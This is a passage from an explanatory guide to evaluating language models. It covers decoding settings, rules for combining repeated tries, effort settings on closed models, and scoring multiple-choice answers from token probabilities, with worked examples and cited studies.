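If "carbon" always leads to "carbon dioxide", the first column is the chance of a right answer, which ranges from 38% to 100% for the same model. Greedy decoding scores highest only because the right token is the most probable. If "nitrogen" had a probability of 0.50 and "carbon" 0.30, greedy decoding would fail every time, while sampling at a temperature of 2 would still be right 29% of the time.

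The settings also affect each other. If a program applies the temperature before top-p, a top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps two tokens at a temperature of 0.5, because their probabilities add up to 0.93 (0.68 + 0.25). At a temperature of 2, the same threshold keeps all four tokens, because the top three add up to only 0.88. If a paper reports the threshold without the temperature, readers cannot tell which tokens the model could choose.

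### Beam search and the most probable text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Mostly" (probability 0.50) or "Carbon" (0.40). After "Mostly", it gives "nitrogen" 0.40 and "carbon" 0.35. After "Carbon", it gives "dioxide" 0.95. Greedy decoding produces "Mostly nitrogen", although its probability is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 and that of "Carbon dioxide" is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. With sampling at a temperature of 1, more than half of the replies would name carbon dioxide, but an evaluator who used greedy decoding would record nitrogen.

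*Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a width of $b$, the program extends each text with every possible token, multiplies the token probabilities in each result, and keeps the $b$ texts with the highest products. A width of 2 is enough to find "Carbon dioxide" in the example. The search can still miss the most probable text, because it discards any unfinished text outside the top $b$ and never returns to it.

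A more probable text is not necessarily a better one. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability means a sequence is typical of the language, not that it is correct. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) reported that beam search and similar methods produced bland, repetitive text in open-ended writing, and proposed top-p sampling instead. This result explains why developers adopted sampling, but the models tested predated today's chatbots, so it does not predict how a current model would behave.

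A later comparison, *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma, 2024), found only small differences between decoding methods. Two versions of Llama 3 8B continued real conversations, and the study measured how closely their replies resembled the human ones in features such as politeness, empathy and length. Compared with greedy decoding, beam search improved the resemblance on average by 3.82% with two beams and by 0.21% with eight. Top-p sampling improved it by 2.50% at a threshold of 0.7 and worsened it by 2.67% at a threshold of 1, which keeps every token.

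These differences are hard to tell from noise. The researchers also tried top-k with $k$ = 1 and top-p with a threshold of 0. Both settings leave only the most probable token, so they should reproduce the greedy replies, but their results were 1.64% and 2.35% better than greedy decoding. An effect of two or three per cent in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that one decoding method is better than another.

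### Temperature and accuracy

The effect can be much larger for questions with a right answer. Noarov and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using top-k sampling at four temperatures. They set $k$ to match their own new decoders, which choose how many tokens to keep at each step. These decoders penalize keeping tokens, and a weaker penalty gave a larger $k$. Each cell in the table shows the results of two runs.

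| Temperature | Accuracy with smaller k | Accuracy with larger k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83.6% and 84.7% | 85.1% and 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% and 84.7% | 82.1% and 83.8% |
| 1.0 | 81.2% and 81.2% | 79.2% and 78.5% |
| 1.5 | 76.0% and 76.0% | 43.2% and 58.5% |

Accuracy did not clearly differ between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, given that the standard deviation of each figure is about one percentage point. At 1.5, accuracy collapsed when the program kept many tokens and fell only moderately when it kept few. The rows do not isolate the effect of temperature, because the researchers matched $k$ separately at each temperature.

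A high temperature harms a worked solution more than a one-word answer because the solution has more tokens where an error can occur. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and each carries a 0.1% risk of a choice that ruins the rest. Then 82% of solutions avoid such a choice (0.999 to the power of 200). If a higher temperature raises the risk to 0.5%, only 37% do.

Raising the temperature is also a poor way to get varied solutions. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first word of solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". The most probable opener had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013. When the researchers forced the model to start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the first. Sampling would rarely produce this opener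 even at a temperature of 2, where the chance of seeing it at least once in eight replies was about 1.4%. That temperature also increases the risk of error at every later step.

### One try, one success or every try

Because sampled replies vary, many evaluators ask each question several times. They then need a rule for combining the results, and this rule is as much a part of the measurement as the marking scheme. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and the attempts are independent, then

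$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ right}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ right}) = p^k$$

The table applies these rules, and the rule that at least three of five replies must be right, to three invented models.

| Model | One try | At least three of five | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
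| Guesses blindly among four options | 25% | 10% | 76% | 0.1% |

The first two models have the same single-try score, but a user who repeated the Mars question would notice a difference. The first model might name carbon dioxide one time and nitrogen the next, while the second model's answer never varies. The blind guesser's result shows that an "at least one of five" score is useless for multiple choice.

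The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the replies. Requiring at least one correct reply suits tasks where correct replies are easy to recognise, as when a test suite checks a computer program. Requiring every reply to be correct suits a model whose work nobody checks. The single-try average describes what a user who asks once can expect.

The choice can also change what an experiment appears to show. Kim and No report models' scores before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 29.8% to 35.6% on one try, but only from 64.0% to 64.8% when one correct answer in eight tries was enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 18.6 and 6.4 points. The training mostly made the models more likely to give answers that they could already find within eight tries. Part of the difference may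 arise because a score that starts higher has less room to rise.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

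Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the answers with a reference. If $c$ of $n$ replies are right, the researchers estimate the two rules for $k$ attempts as

$$\text{at least one right: } 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{all right: } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ replies out of $n$. With five right replies out of six, the single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. Of the 15 ways to pick four replies, only five avoid the wrong one, so the score for "all four right" is 33%, and the score for "at least one right" is 100%.

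The main measure is even stricter. It requires all 16 replies for a family to be correct, four to each of its four questions. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
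| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra is 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 points on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Sol is half a point ahead of Astra if one success is enough, which is well within the margins of error. If all four replies must be right, Sol is 1.7 points behind Astra, which is about as large as the margins of error.

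For the best models, most of the drop comes from requiring correct answers to all four questions in a family, and little comes from repeating one question. Gemini 4 Carbon loses less than two points when it must answer the same question correctly four times. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its score of 93.8% would fall to 0.938⁴ = 77%, close to the actual 80.5%. The last column therefore does not show how often a user would see a model fail on a single question. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

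Such a strict rule also magnifies the effect of other problems, such as refusals and grading errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its replies, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. An audit by another model flagged 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right, and one grading error of this kind is enough to fail a family.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the models would probably do better on everyday questions of the same difficulty. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they answered each one only once rather than four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the consistency scores.

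### Effort settings instead of temperature

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can choose the decoding method freely, but several closed models no longer allow this. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so a tester cannot set a temperature for them. LiteLLM's developers, whose software passes requests to many companies' models, report that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that include a temperature.

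Anthropic returns an error on Claude Opus 5 for any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default, as it did on Opus 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these settings but ignore them, according to the software developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's guide to switching models. This is worse for an evaluator than an error, because a script that sets the temperature to 0 runs normally and its author may then publish a setting that had no effect.

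Testers can instead choose an effort level, which affects how much the model reasons before it answers. The levels for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Effort can change the score a lot. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 replies right in 35.3% of families at low effort and 67.6% at max. Effort isn't a substitute for temperature, though, because it doesn't set how random each draw is.

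The effort setting can also change how models rank. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon led GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure by 86.8% to 74.3%. At the highest level tested, Astra led by 92.4% to 85.8%. The effect of effort also depends on the type of question. Raising it from low to high lifted Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

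Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, still let the tester choose a temperature if reasoning is turned off. But the test then measures how the model performs without reasoning. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a single-try score of 55.0% at minimal effort, where it produced no reasoning tokens, compared with 83.8% at high effort.

The same effort label can stand for different numbers of tokens in different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 and advises users to test the levels again. The default is medium for GPT-6.1 Sol and high for Claude Opus 5, so running both at default settings means running them at different effort levels. Even the highest level tested may not be each model's maximum. Kelly and colleagues ran the Claude models at max, but GPT-6 Astra at xhigh, one level below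 its maximum.

A new model version can also change the test condition even if the evaluator's script stays the same. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5, so part of the difference between the two scores would come from the reasoning setting.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually treat it as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical probabilities should produce identical text. In practice, the probabilities can vary slightly from one run to the next.

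Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token. A server normally processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect how the chip groups the additions. Two identical requests may therefore produce slightly different probabilities, depending on how busy the server is.

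A tiny difference in token probabilities between runs usually has no effect on the text. But if "carbon" has a probability of 0.41000 in one run and "nitrogen" has 0.40999, a tiny change can reverse their order in another run. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may then be completely different. A long passage of reasoning contains more of these near-ties than a one-word answer.

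Companies also change their software and hardware. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a *seed*, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws. The page lists the seed as deprecated and includes the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed". It refers users to a fingerprint in each reply that helps them notice changes in the system behind the model.

Identical replies do not prove that a model is reliable. If a model using greedy decoding answers "carbon dioxide" five times, the evaluator has only seen the same choice repeated. Asking the question in five different wordings would reveal more about the model's reliability.

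### What to fix, repeat and report

Before the test, an evaluator should fix the model version, the prompt, the effort level, the tools and the maximum length of a reply. For a downloadable model, the evaluator should also fix the decoding method, the temperature, the thresholds and the order in which the program applies them. If the provider controls these settings, the evaluator should record them as "provider's default, not adjustable". The settings should match the intended use of the model. An evaluator who searches for the highest-scoring settings should use separate questions for the search, because otherwise the reported score will be too high.

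The length limit needs particular care at high effort levels, because on Claude Opus 5 it covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the two highest levels. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the limit in only 2.0% of its replies, but these replies affected 14.7% of the families.

The value of repeating each question depends on why the scores vary. Let $V$ be the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right, and $W$ the average variance between replies to the same question. With $m$ questions drawn at random from a larger pool and $n$ independent replies to each, the standard error of the average score is

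$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V + W/n}{m}}$$

Suppose the two invented models with a single-try score of 60% each answer 100 questions. For the model that is right 60% of the time on every question, $V$ = 0 and $W$ = 0.24, so collecting five replies per question instead of one reduces the standard error from 4.9 to 2.2 percentage points. For the model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, $V$ = 0.24 and $W$ = 0. Repeating the questions leaves its standard error at 4.9 points, and only adding more questions can reduce it. A small trial with a few replies per question is enough to estimate which case a model is closer to.

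The evaluator should choose the rule for combining replies before seeing the results, and publish how many replies were right for each question so that readers can apply a different rule. A sufficient description of an invented test on the planets might read: "We asked 200 questions, each five times in separate conversations, at high effort, with the provider's default sampling, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens. We counted refusals and unfinished replies as wrong. Overall, 81% of replies were right, and all five replies were right on 66% of questions."

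## Computing an answer from token probabilities

If an evaluator can read a model's token probabilities, a program can calculate the model's answer from them, without randomly sampling a reply and searching it for the chosen letter. Several formulas exist for this calculation, and they can give different answers from the same probabilities.

### Scoring the letters

In *first-token scoring*, the program shows the model the question with its lettered options and ends the prompt where the answer should begin. It then picks the option letter that the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used this method with three small downloadable models. They told each model to reply with only a letter, read the raw scores of the tokens A, B, C and D at the last position of the prompt, and converted those four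 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Rescaling the option probabilities to sum to 1 hides any probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose that after the Mars question a model gives A 0.19, B 0.235, C 0.025 and D 0.05, and gives the other 0.50 to words such as "The" that could begin a sentence. Dividing the four figures by their sum gives 0.38, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.10, making B the answer. A model that put almost all its probability on the letters could produce the same results.

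The program also has to look up the right token. Many vocabularies contain one token for "A" at the start of a line and another for "A" after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that it is the same token as the letter in the answer.

Letter scoring works only if the model has learned the multiple-choice format, and many *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, have not. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues found that the base model Pythia-6.7B got 24.9% right when they scored its letters, which is chance, and 72.6% when they scored the wording of the options instead. In another model, OLMo-7B-0424, the letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion training tokens, and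 then overtook the wording score. A small model with a chance-level letter score may therefore have learned many of the answers.

### Scoring the wording of the options

*Option-text scoring* uses the probability of each option's full wording instead of its letter. The program gives the model only the question, then calculates how probable each option is as the continuation by multiplying its token probabilities, as described earlier. Because the prompt doesn't list the options, their order can't affect the result, but the method also can't handle "none of the above".

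There are four common ways to turn these probabilities into a score. For an option $a$ with $n$ tokens and $c$ characters, a question $x$, and a neutral text $u$ such as "Answer:", they are

$$\log P(a \mid x), \qquad \frac{\log P(a \mid x)}{n}, \qquad \frac{\log P(a \mid x)}{c}, \qquad \log\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid u)}$$

The first is the total log-probability, the next two divide it by length, and the last corrects it for how likely the option is without the question. The table applies three of them to another hypothetical model. The per-token column shows the average log-probability converted back into a probability, and the last column shows the ratio inside the logarithm.

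| Option | Total probability after the question | Average per token | Probability without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| oxygen | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| argon | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

Nitrogen has the highest total probability, so the model gets the question wrong by that measure. Carbon dioxide scores highest on the per-token average and the ratio. It also scores highest per character, at −0.13 against −0.18 for nitrogen, if the space before each word counts as a character.

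Dividing by length offsets a disadvantage of longer answers, since each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. But it can overcompensate. After "carbon", the next token is easy to predict, which raises the average. If the options included "carbon monoxide" with a total probability of 0.045, its average would be 0.21 per token, and it would score higher than nitrogen, which is more than four times as probable. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using options with the same number of tokens, such as "16-bit", but few benchmarks allow such a free choice of answers.

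*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the correction for an option's probability without the question, which measures how much the question raises the probability of each option. "Oxygen" is a common word that the model might produce after any question about gases, so its probability of 0.18 is weak evidence that the model associates it with Mars. "Carbon dioxide" is rarer, and the question makes it 7.5 times as likely.

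Holtzman and colleagues kept a few words in the neutral text to suggest the type of task, because they found that the models' estimates for an option with no context at all varied widely. For questions about causes, such as "The bar closed because", they used only the word "because".

The ratio has a weakness of its own, which is that it can depend on a very small number. If the model had given "argon" a probability of 0.002 without the question instead of 0.01, its ratio would have been 10 and argon would have won with a probability of only 0.02. Bayes' rule gives another view of the correction:

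$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)}$$

Since $P(x)$ is the same for all options, the rule picks the answer that would make the question most probable. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out that this penalises an option that answers many different questions, because each of those questions is then less probable.

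Researchers sometimes convert the options' total probabilities to percentages by dividing each one by their sum. In an example from *JET* (2026), probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 for two answers become 0.75 and 0.25. On the Mars question, nitrogen would get 36%, oxygen 33%, carbon dioxide 27% and argon 4%. These percentages apply only to this set of options, and adding or repeating an option changes all of them.

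### Competition between wordings

The four options in the Mars example have a total probability of only 0.55. Most of the rest went to "CO2", which has a probability of 0.40 but isn't an option. If the program counted "CO2" as carbon dioxide, the right answer would have 0.55 and nitrogen 0.20. Different wordings of one answer share a limited amount of probability, and the benchmark scores only one of them. Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition*. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model is more likely to write "bathtub", which leaves less probability for the listed wording.

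They tested the scoring rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with no worked examples in the prompt. The table shows four of the results for the largest GPT-3 model. In the first column of results, the program picked whichever option was most probable when the question was left out.

| Benchmark | Without the question | Total probability | Per-token average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
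| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction raised the OpenBookQA score by almost 25 points but lowered the ARC-Easy score by about 10. The first column suggests why. On OpenBookQA, the option that sounded most natural by itself was right only 10.6% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%, so removing the preference for it helped. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the most natural option was right more often than chance, so the correction removed a useful clue. If so, some of the gain on OpenBookQA comes from how its distractors were written, not from correcting for competing wordings.

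Wiegreffe and colleagues argued more generally that higher accuracy doesn't show that a method has reduced the competition between wordings, since accuracy can rise for other reasons. The correction never adds the probability of "CO2" to that of "carbon dioxide", so it may pick a different answer than adding the probabilities of all wordings would.

Nobody can list every wording, so they looked for a limit on the damage instead. If $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the most and second most probable options, competition can't have changed the choice when

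$$1 - \sum_i P(a_i \mid x) < P(a_{(1)} \mid x) - P(a_{(2)} \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability assigned to anything other than the listed options. On the Mars question it is 0.45, and the gap between nitrogen and oxygen is only 0.02, so competition may have changed the choice. If the prompt lists the options, the model might instead give carbon dioxide 0.62, nitrogen 0.30, oxygen 0.04 and argon 0.01. That leaves 0.03, and even if all of it belonged to other names for nitrogen, carbon dioxide would still be the most probable answer.

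Listing the options in the prompt did have this effect in their experiments with six models and three benchmarks. For the models trained to follow instructions, two worked examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition in at least 95% of questions. But accuracy didn't always rise, and it fell substantially for the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, even though listing the options made them put much more probability on those options.

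That result shows that a model can put nearly all its probability on the listed options and still choose poorly among them. It doesn't prove that competition is harmless, because listing the options also changes the task. The model has to read and compare them, which some base models do badly. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the correction helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing them.

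Newer evidence supports the original concern about wording, but not the original remedy. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both sets should have learned the same facts. The table shows the ARC-Easy results for their smallest models, with one billion parameters, each tested in the language it was trained on.

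| Scoring method | English model | Spanish model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| Corrected | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Written answer, exact match | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

The gap disappeared when the models wrote their answers, but none of the usual rules for computing an answer from token probabilities removed it. The two models may still differ in what they learned, since translation loses some information, and exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The researchers therefore also trained an English model on text machine-translated into Spanish and back, and it had the same sensitivity to wording.

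A further test replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest English model and about 14 for the two larger ones. The higher accuracy overstates the models' knowledge, because the most probable of several wordings is always at least as probable as the original, even for an option the model would not otherwise select. Replacing only the distractors in the same way lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

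Their remedy, ParaEval, has a language model write about five paraphrases of each option and scores the option by its most probable wording. On the Mars question, "carbon dioxide" would then score 0.40 through "CO2" and beat "nitrogen" unless a paraphrase of "nitrogen" scored higher. The method reduced the gaps between matched models by 14% to 96%, to less than a point. However, absolute scores may be slightly too high because only the correct option can gain an extra wording. The model that writes the paraphrases also answers the question in its own words, and that answer is added as a wording only if it is correct.

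### How benchmark standards choose a rule

For years, researchers had used different rules to compute answers from token probabilities, often without reporting them. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions, both obtained with 25 worked examples. The model scored 60.2% when its answers were computed from the wording of the options and 78.6% when they were computed from the option letters. In the first source, Llama 3 8B appeared about as good as the older Llama 2 13B (59.4%). In the second source, it scored 11 points higher than Llama 2 13B.

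OLMES prescribes a rule for each of ten benchmarks:

- The correction applies to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unusual words.
- Division by characters applies to ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU and two sets of everyday questions, PIQA and Social IQA, mostly because it gave the highest scores there at a low cost.
- BoolQ and WinoGrande use the total probability. BoolQ's only answers are "yes" and "no", and "yes" would gain from division by characters merely because it has one more letter. Seven of the 15 models tested did score best that way, but Gu and colleagues rejected it as an accident of spelling. In WinoGrande, the program scores the same words after different beginnings, so length makes no difference.

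The choice of scoring method matters most where the options differ in length or familiarity. Averaged over the 15 models, OpenBookQA scores ranged from 33.0% with total probability to 54.1% with the correction. On HellaSwag, dividing by the number of characters gave 74.5% and the correction gave 61.2%. The average MMLU score varied by less than three points between methods.

Gu and colleagues also have evaluators run both letter scoring and option-text scoring and report the higher result. This avoids underrating weak models that haven't yet learned the letter format and strong models whose abilities option-text scoring misses. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letter scoring but only 69.0% with option-text scoring.

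Neighbouring rows of a results table may contain different measurements. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B's score of 54.2% comes from the probabilities of the option text, while Llama 2 13B's 67.3% comes from those of the option letters. The larger model leads by 2.0 points when both models are scored on option text and by 14.7 when both are scored on letters. The published gap of 13.1 points therefore mostly reflects the larger model's greater skill at answering multiple-choice questions by letter.

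Some researchers have adopted the rules, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies them benchmark by benchmark. No rule works best everywhere, though. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing by the number of characters often worked better than dividing by the number of tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, but that dividing by tokens often worked better for small models trained to write the answer's label.

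*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) objects that OLMES chose its rules by convention and by the accuracy they produced, because a rule that gives higher scores isn't necessarily more informative. The paper looks instead for scores that rise as training continues, are clearly above chance, and keep models in a stable order from one point in training to the next. It applies these criteria to 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion.

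In their first example, they ranked six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, with two defensible procedures. One scored the text of each option by its total probability and reported accuracy, while the other scored the option letters and reported the probability of the correct answer. The rankings were largely reversed (Kendall's tau was −0.6), and the collection that came first in one came last in the other. The procedures also differed in how they averaged and rescaled the scores, so the scoring rule isn't the only possible cause.

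In pairs of procedures that differed in a single choice, option text won 76% of its comparisons for the small models and 61% for the larger ones, while letters won 20% and 38%. At separating models from chance, the correction won 66% of its comparisons for the small models but only 17% for the larger ones. This fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that the correction helps more capable models less. The trend is suggestive at best, because there were only three larger models.

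The clearest result was that, for small models, averaging the probability of the correct option won 93% of comparisons, while counting right choices won 6%. For the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. If a model's probability for "carbon dioxide" rises from 0.05 to 0.15 during training, the average rises too, but the count stays at zero as long as "nitrogen" has a probability of 0.20. Qian and colleagues note that a procedure can meet all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability, so their method doesn't replace evidence of validity.

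### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary and score any text. In 2021 this was also possible for some closed models. Holtzman and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's API to score text with GPT-3.

As of late 2026, computing an answer from token probabilities no longer works for OpenAI's strongest models. The GPT-6 models' restriction on temperature during reasoning also applies to token probabilities, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason, never return them.

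Even the models that can run without reasoning give only partial access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page, the interface returns probabilities only for the tokens the model wrote and for up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position. A written token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999, which a program must not add up as a real log-probability.

First-token scoring is possible under these limits if all the option letters are among the 20, but option-text scoring generally isn't possible. If the model writes "nitrogen", the list of alternatives may include "carbon", but it won't include the probability of "dioxide" after "carbon".

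A documented feature may also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off could get the probability of the token the model wrote, but got a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still returned the error. An evaluator should run a trial request before designing a test that relies on these probabilities.

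Some researchers ask closed models for a judgement instead. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, compares the probabilities of two sentences for downloadable models, but asks GPT-5 to name the more likely one. GPT-5's answer is a written choice between A and B, which doesn't show the probability it assigns to either sentence.

### What repeated sampling can replace

An evaluator without access to the probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the invented model wrote 100 replies at a temperature of 1, it would answer "CO2" about 40 times, "nitrogen" 20 times, "oxygen" 18 times and "carbon dioxide" 15 times. A person, or a model used to match equivalent answers, can count "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" together, so the right answer's share is about 55%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

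For this purpose, grouping sampled answers and counting each group is better than using any of the four formulas, because it directly adds up the different wordings of an answer. It also works for reasoning models. However, the grouping adds errors, and Wiegreffe and colleagues regard estimates from sampling and clustering as noisy. Each group's share of the samples also depends on the provider's decoding settings.

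Sampling is a poor substitute for token probabilities when small probabilities matter. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 would appear at least once in only 12% of batches that size. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 during training would be almost invisible in the samples, though the token probabilities would show it immediately.

The corrected score is impractical to obtain for similar reasons. It needs the probability of "carbon dioxide" without the question, which is 0.02 in the example. A sample of 100 replies would have a 13% chance of never containing the phrase, which would leave the ratio undefined. A chatbot given only the word "Answer:" would also probably ask what the question was.

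Sampling also cannot score a text that the model would almost never write. A test that compares two long sentences, each with a probability of one in a billion, needs the probabilities themselves.

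## What token probabilities reveal and what they hide

Linguists test whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences. They use *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model that consistently gives the correct sentence the higher probability has learned the rule in some form. Researchers can also ask the model whether a sentence is good English. The two methods often give different results, and researchers disagree about which one shows what the model knows.

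### Sentence probabilities and answers about sentences

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with direct probability measurement in three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. The tasks in its four experiments are progressively less similar to next-word prediction, which language models are trained to do.

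| Task | Direct reading | Question put to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose between two words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of both sentences in a minimal pair | Is this a good sentence of English? (once for each sentence) |
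| Compare two sentences | The same as in the third task | Which of these two sentences is better English? |

The researchers tried three wordings of the question for each task. They measured the answers as probabilities too, for example by checking whether "Yes" was more probable than "No". The experiments therefore compare the probability of a sentence with the probability of an answer about that sentence, and neither measurement uses a full written reply.

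The direct reading almost always gave the best results. There were a few exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. The two kinds of score agreed less as the tasks moved further from predicting the next word.

The third experiment slightly favors the direct method, which uses both sentences of a pair, while each question shows only one. The fourth removes this difference by including both sentences in each question. Every model that performed above chance did better on these questions, but the direct method still generally scored higher.

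Hu and Levy interpret the gap using the linguistic distinction between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion, perhaps when tired or distracted. They suggest that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to questions correspond to its performance. On this view, a model's answers can leave out information that its probabilities contain.

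The linguist Roni Katzir argued that language models have no distinction between competence and performance, so their failures are failures of competence. People who misread a sentence can reread it and get it right, but a model with the same weights and the same text computes the same probabilities every time, so more time would not help it. But worked examples in the prompt, or a chance to reason before answering, can correct a model's mistakes, as Hu and Levy point out in reply.

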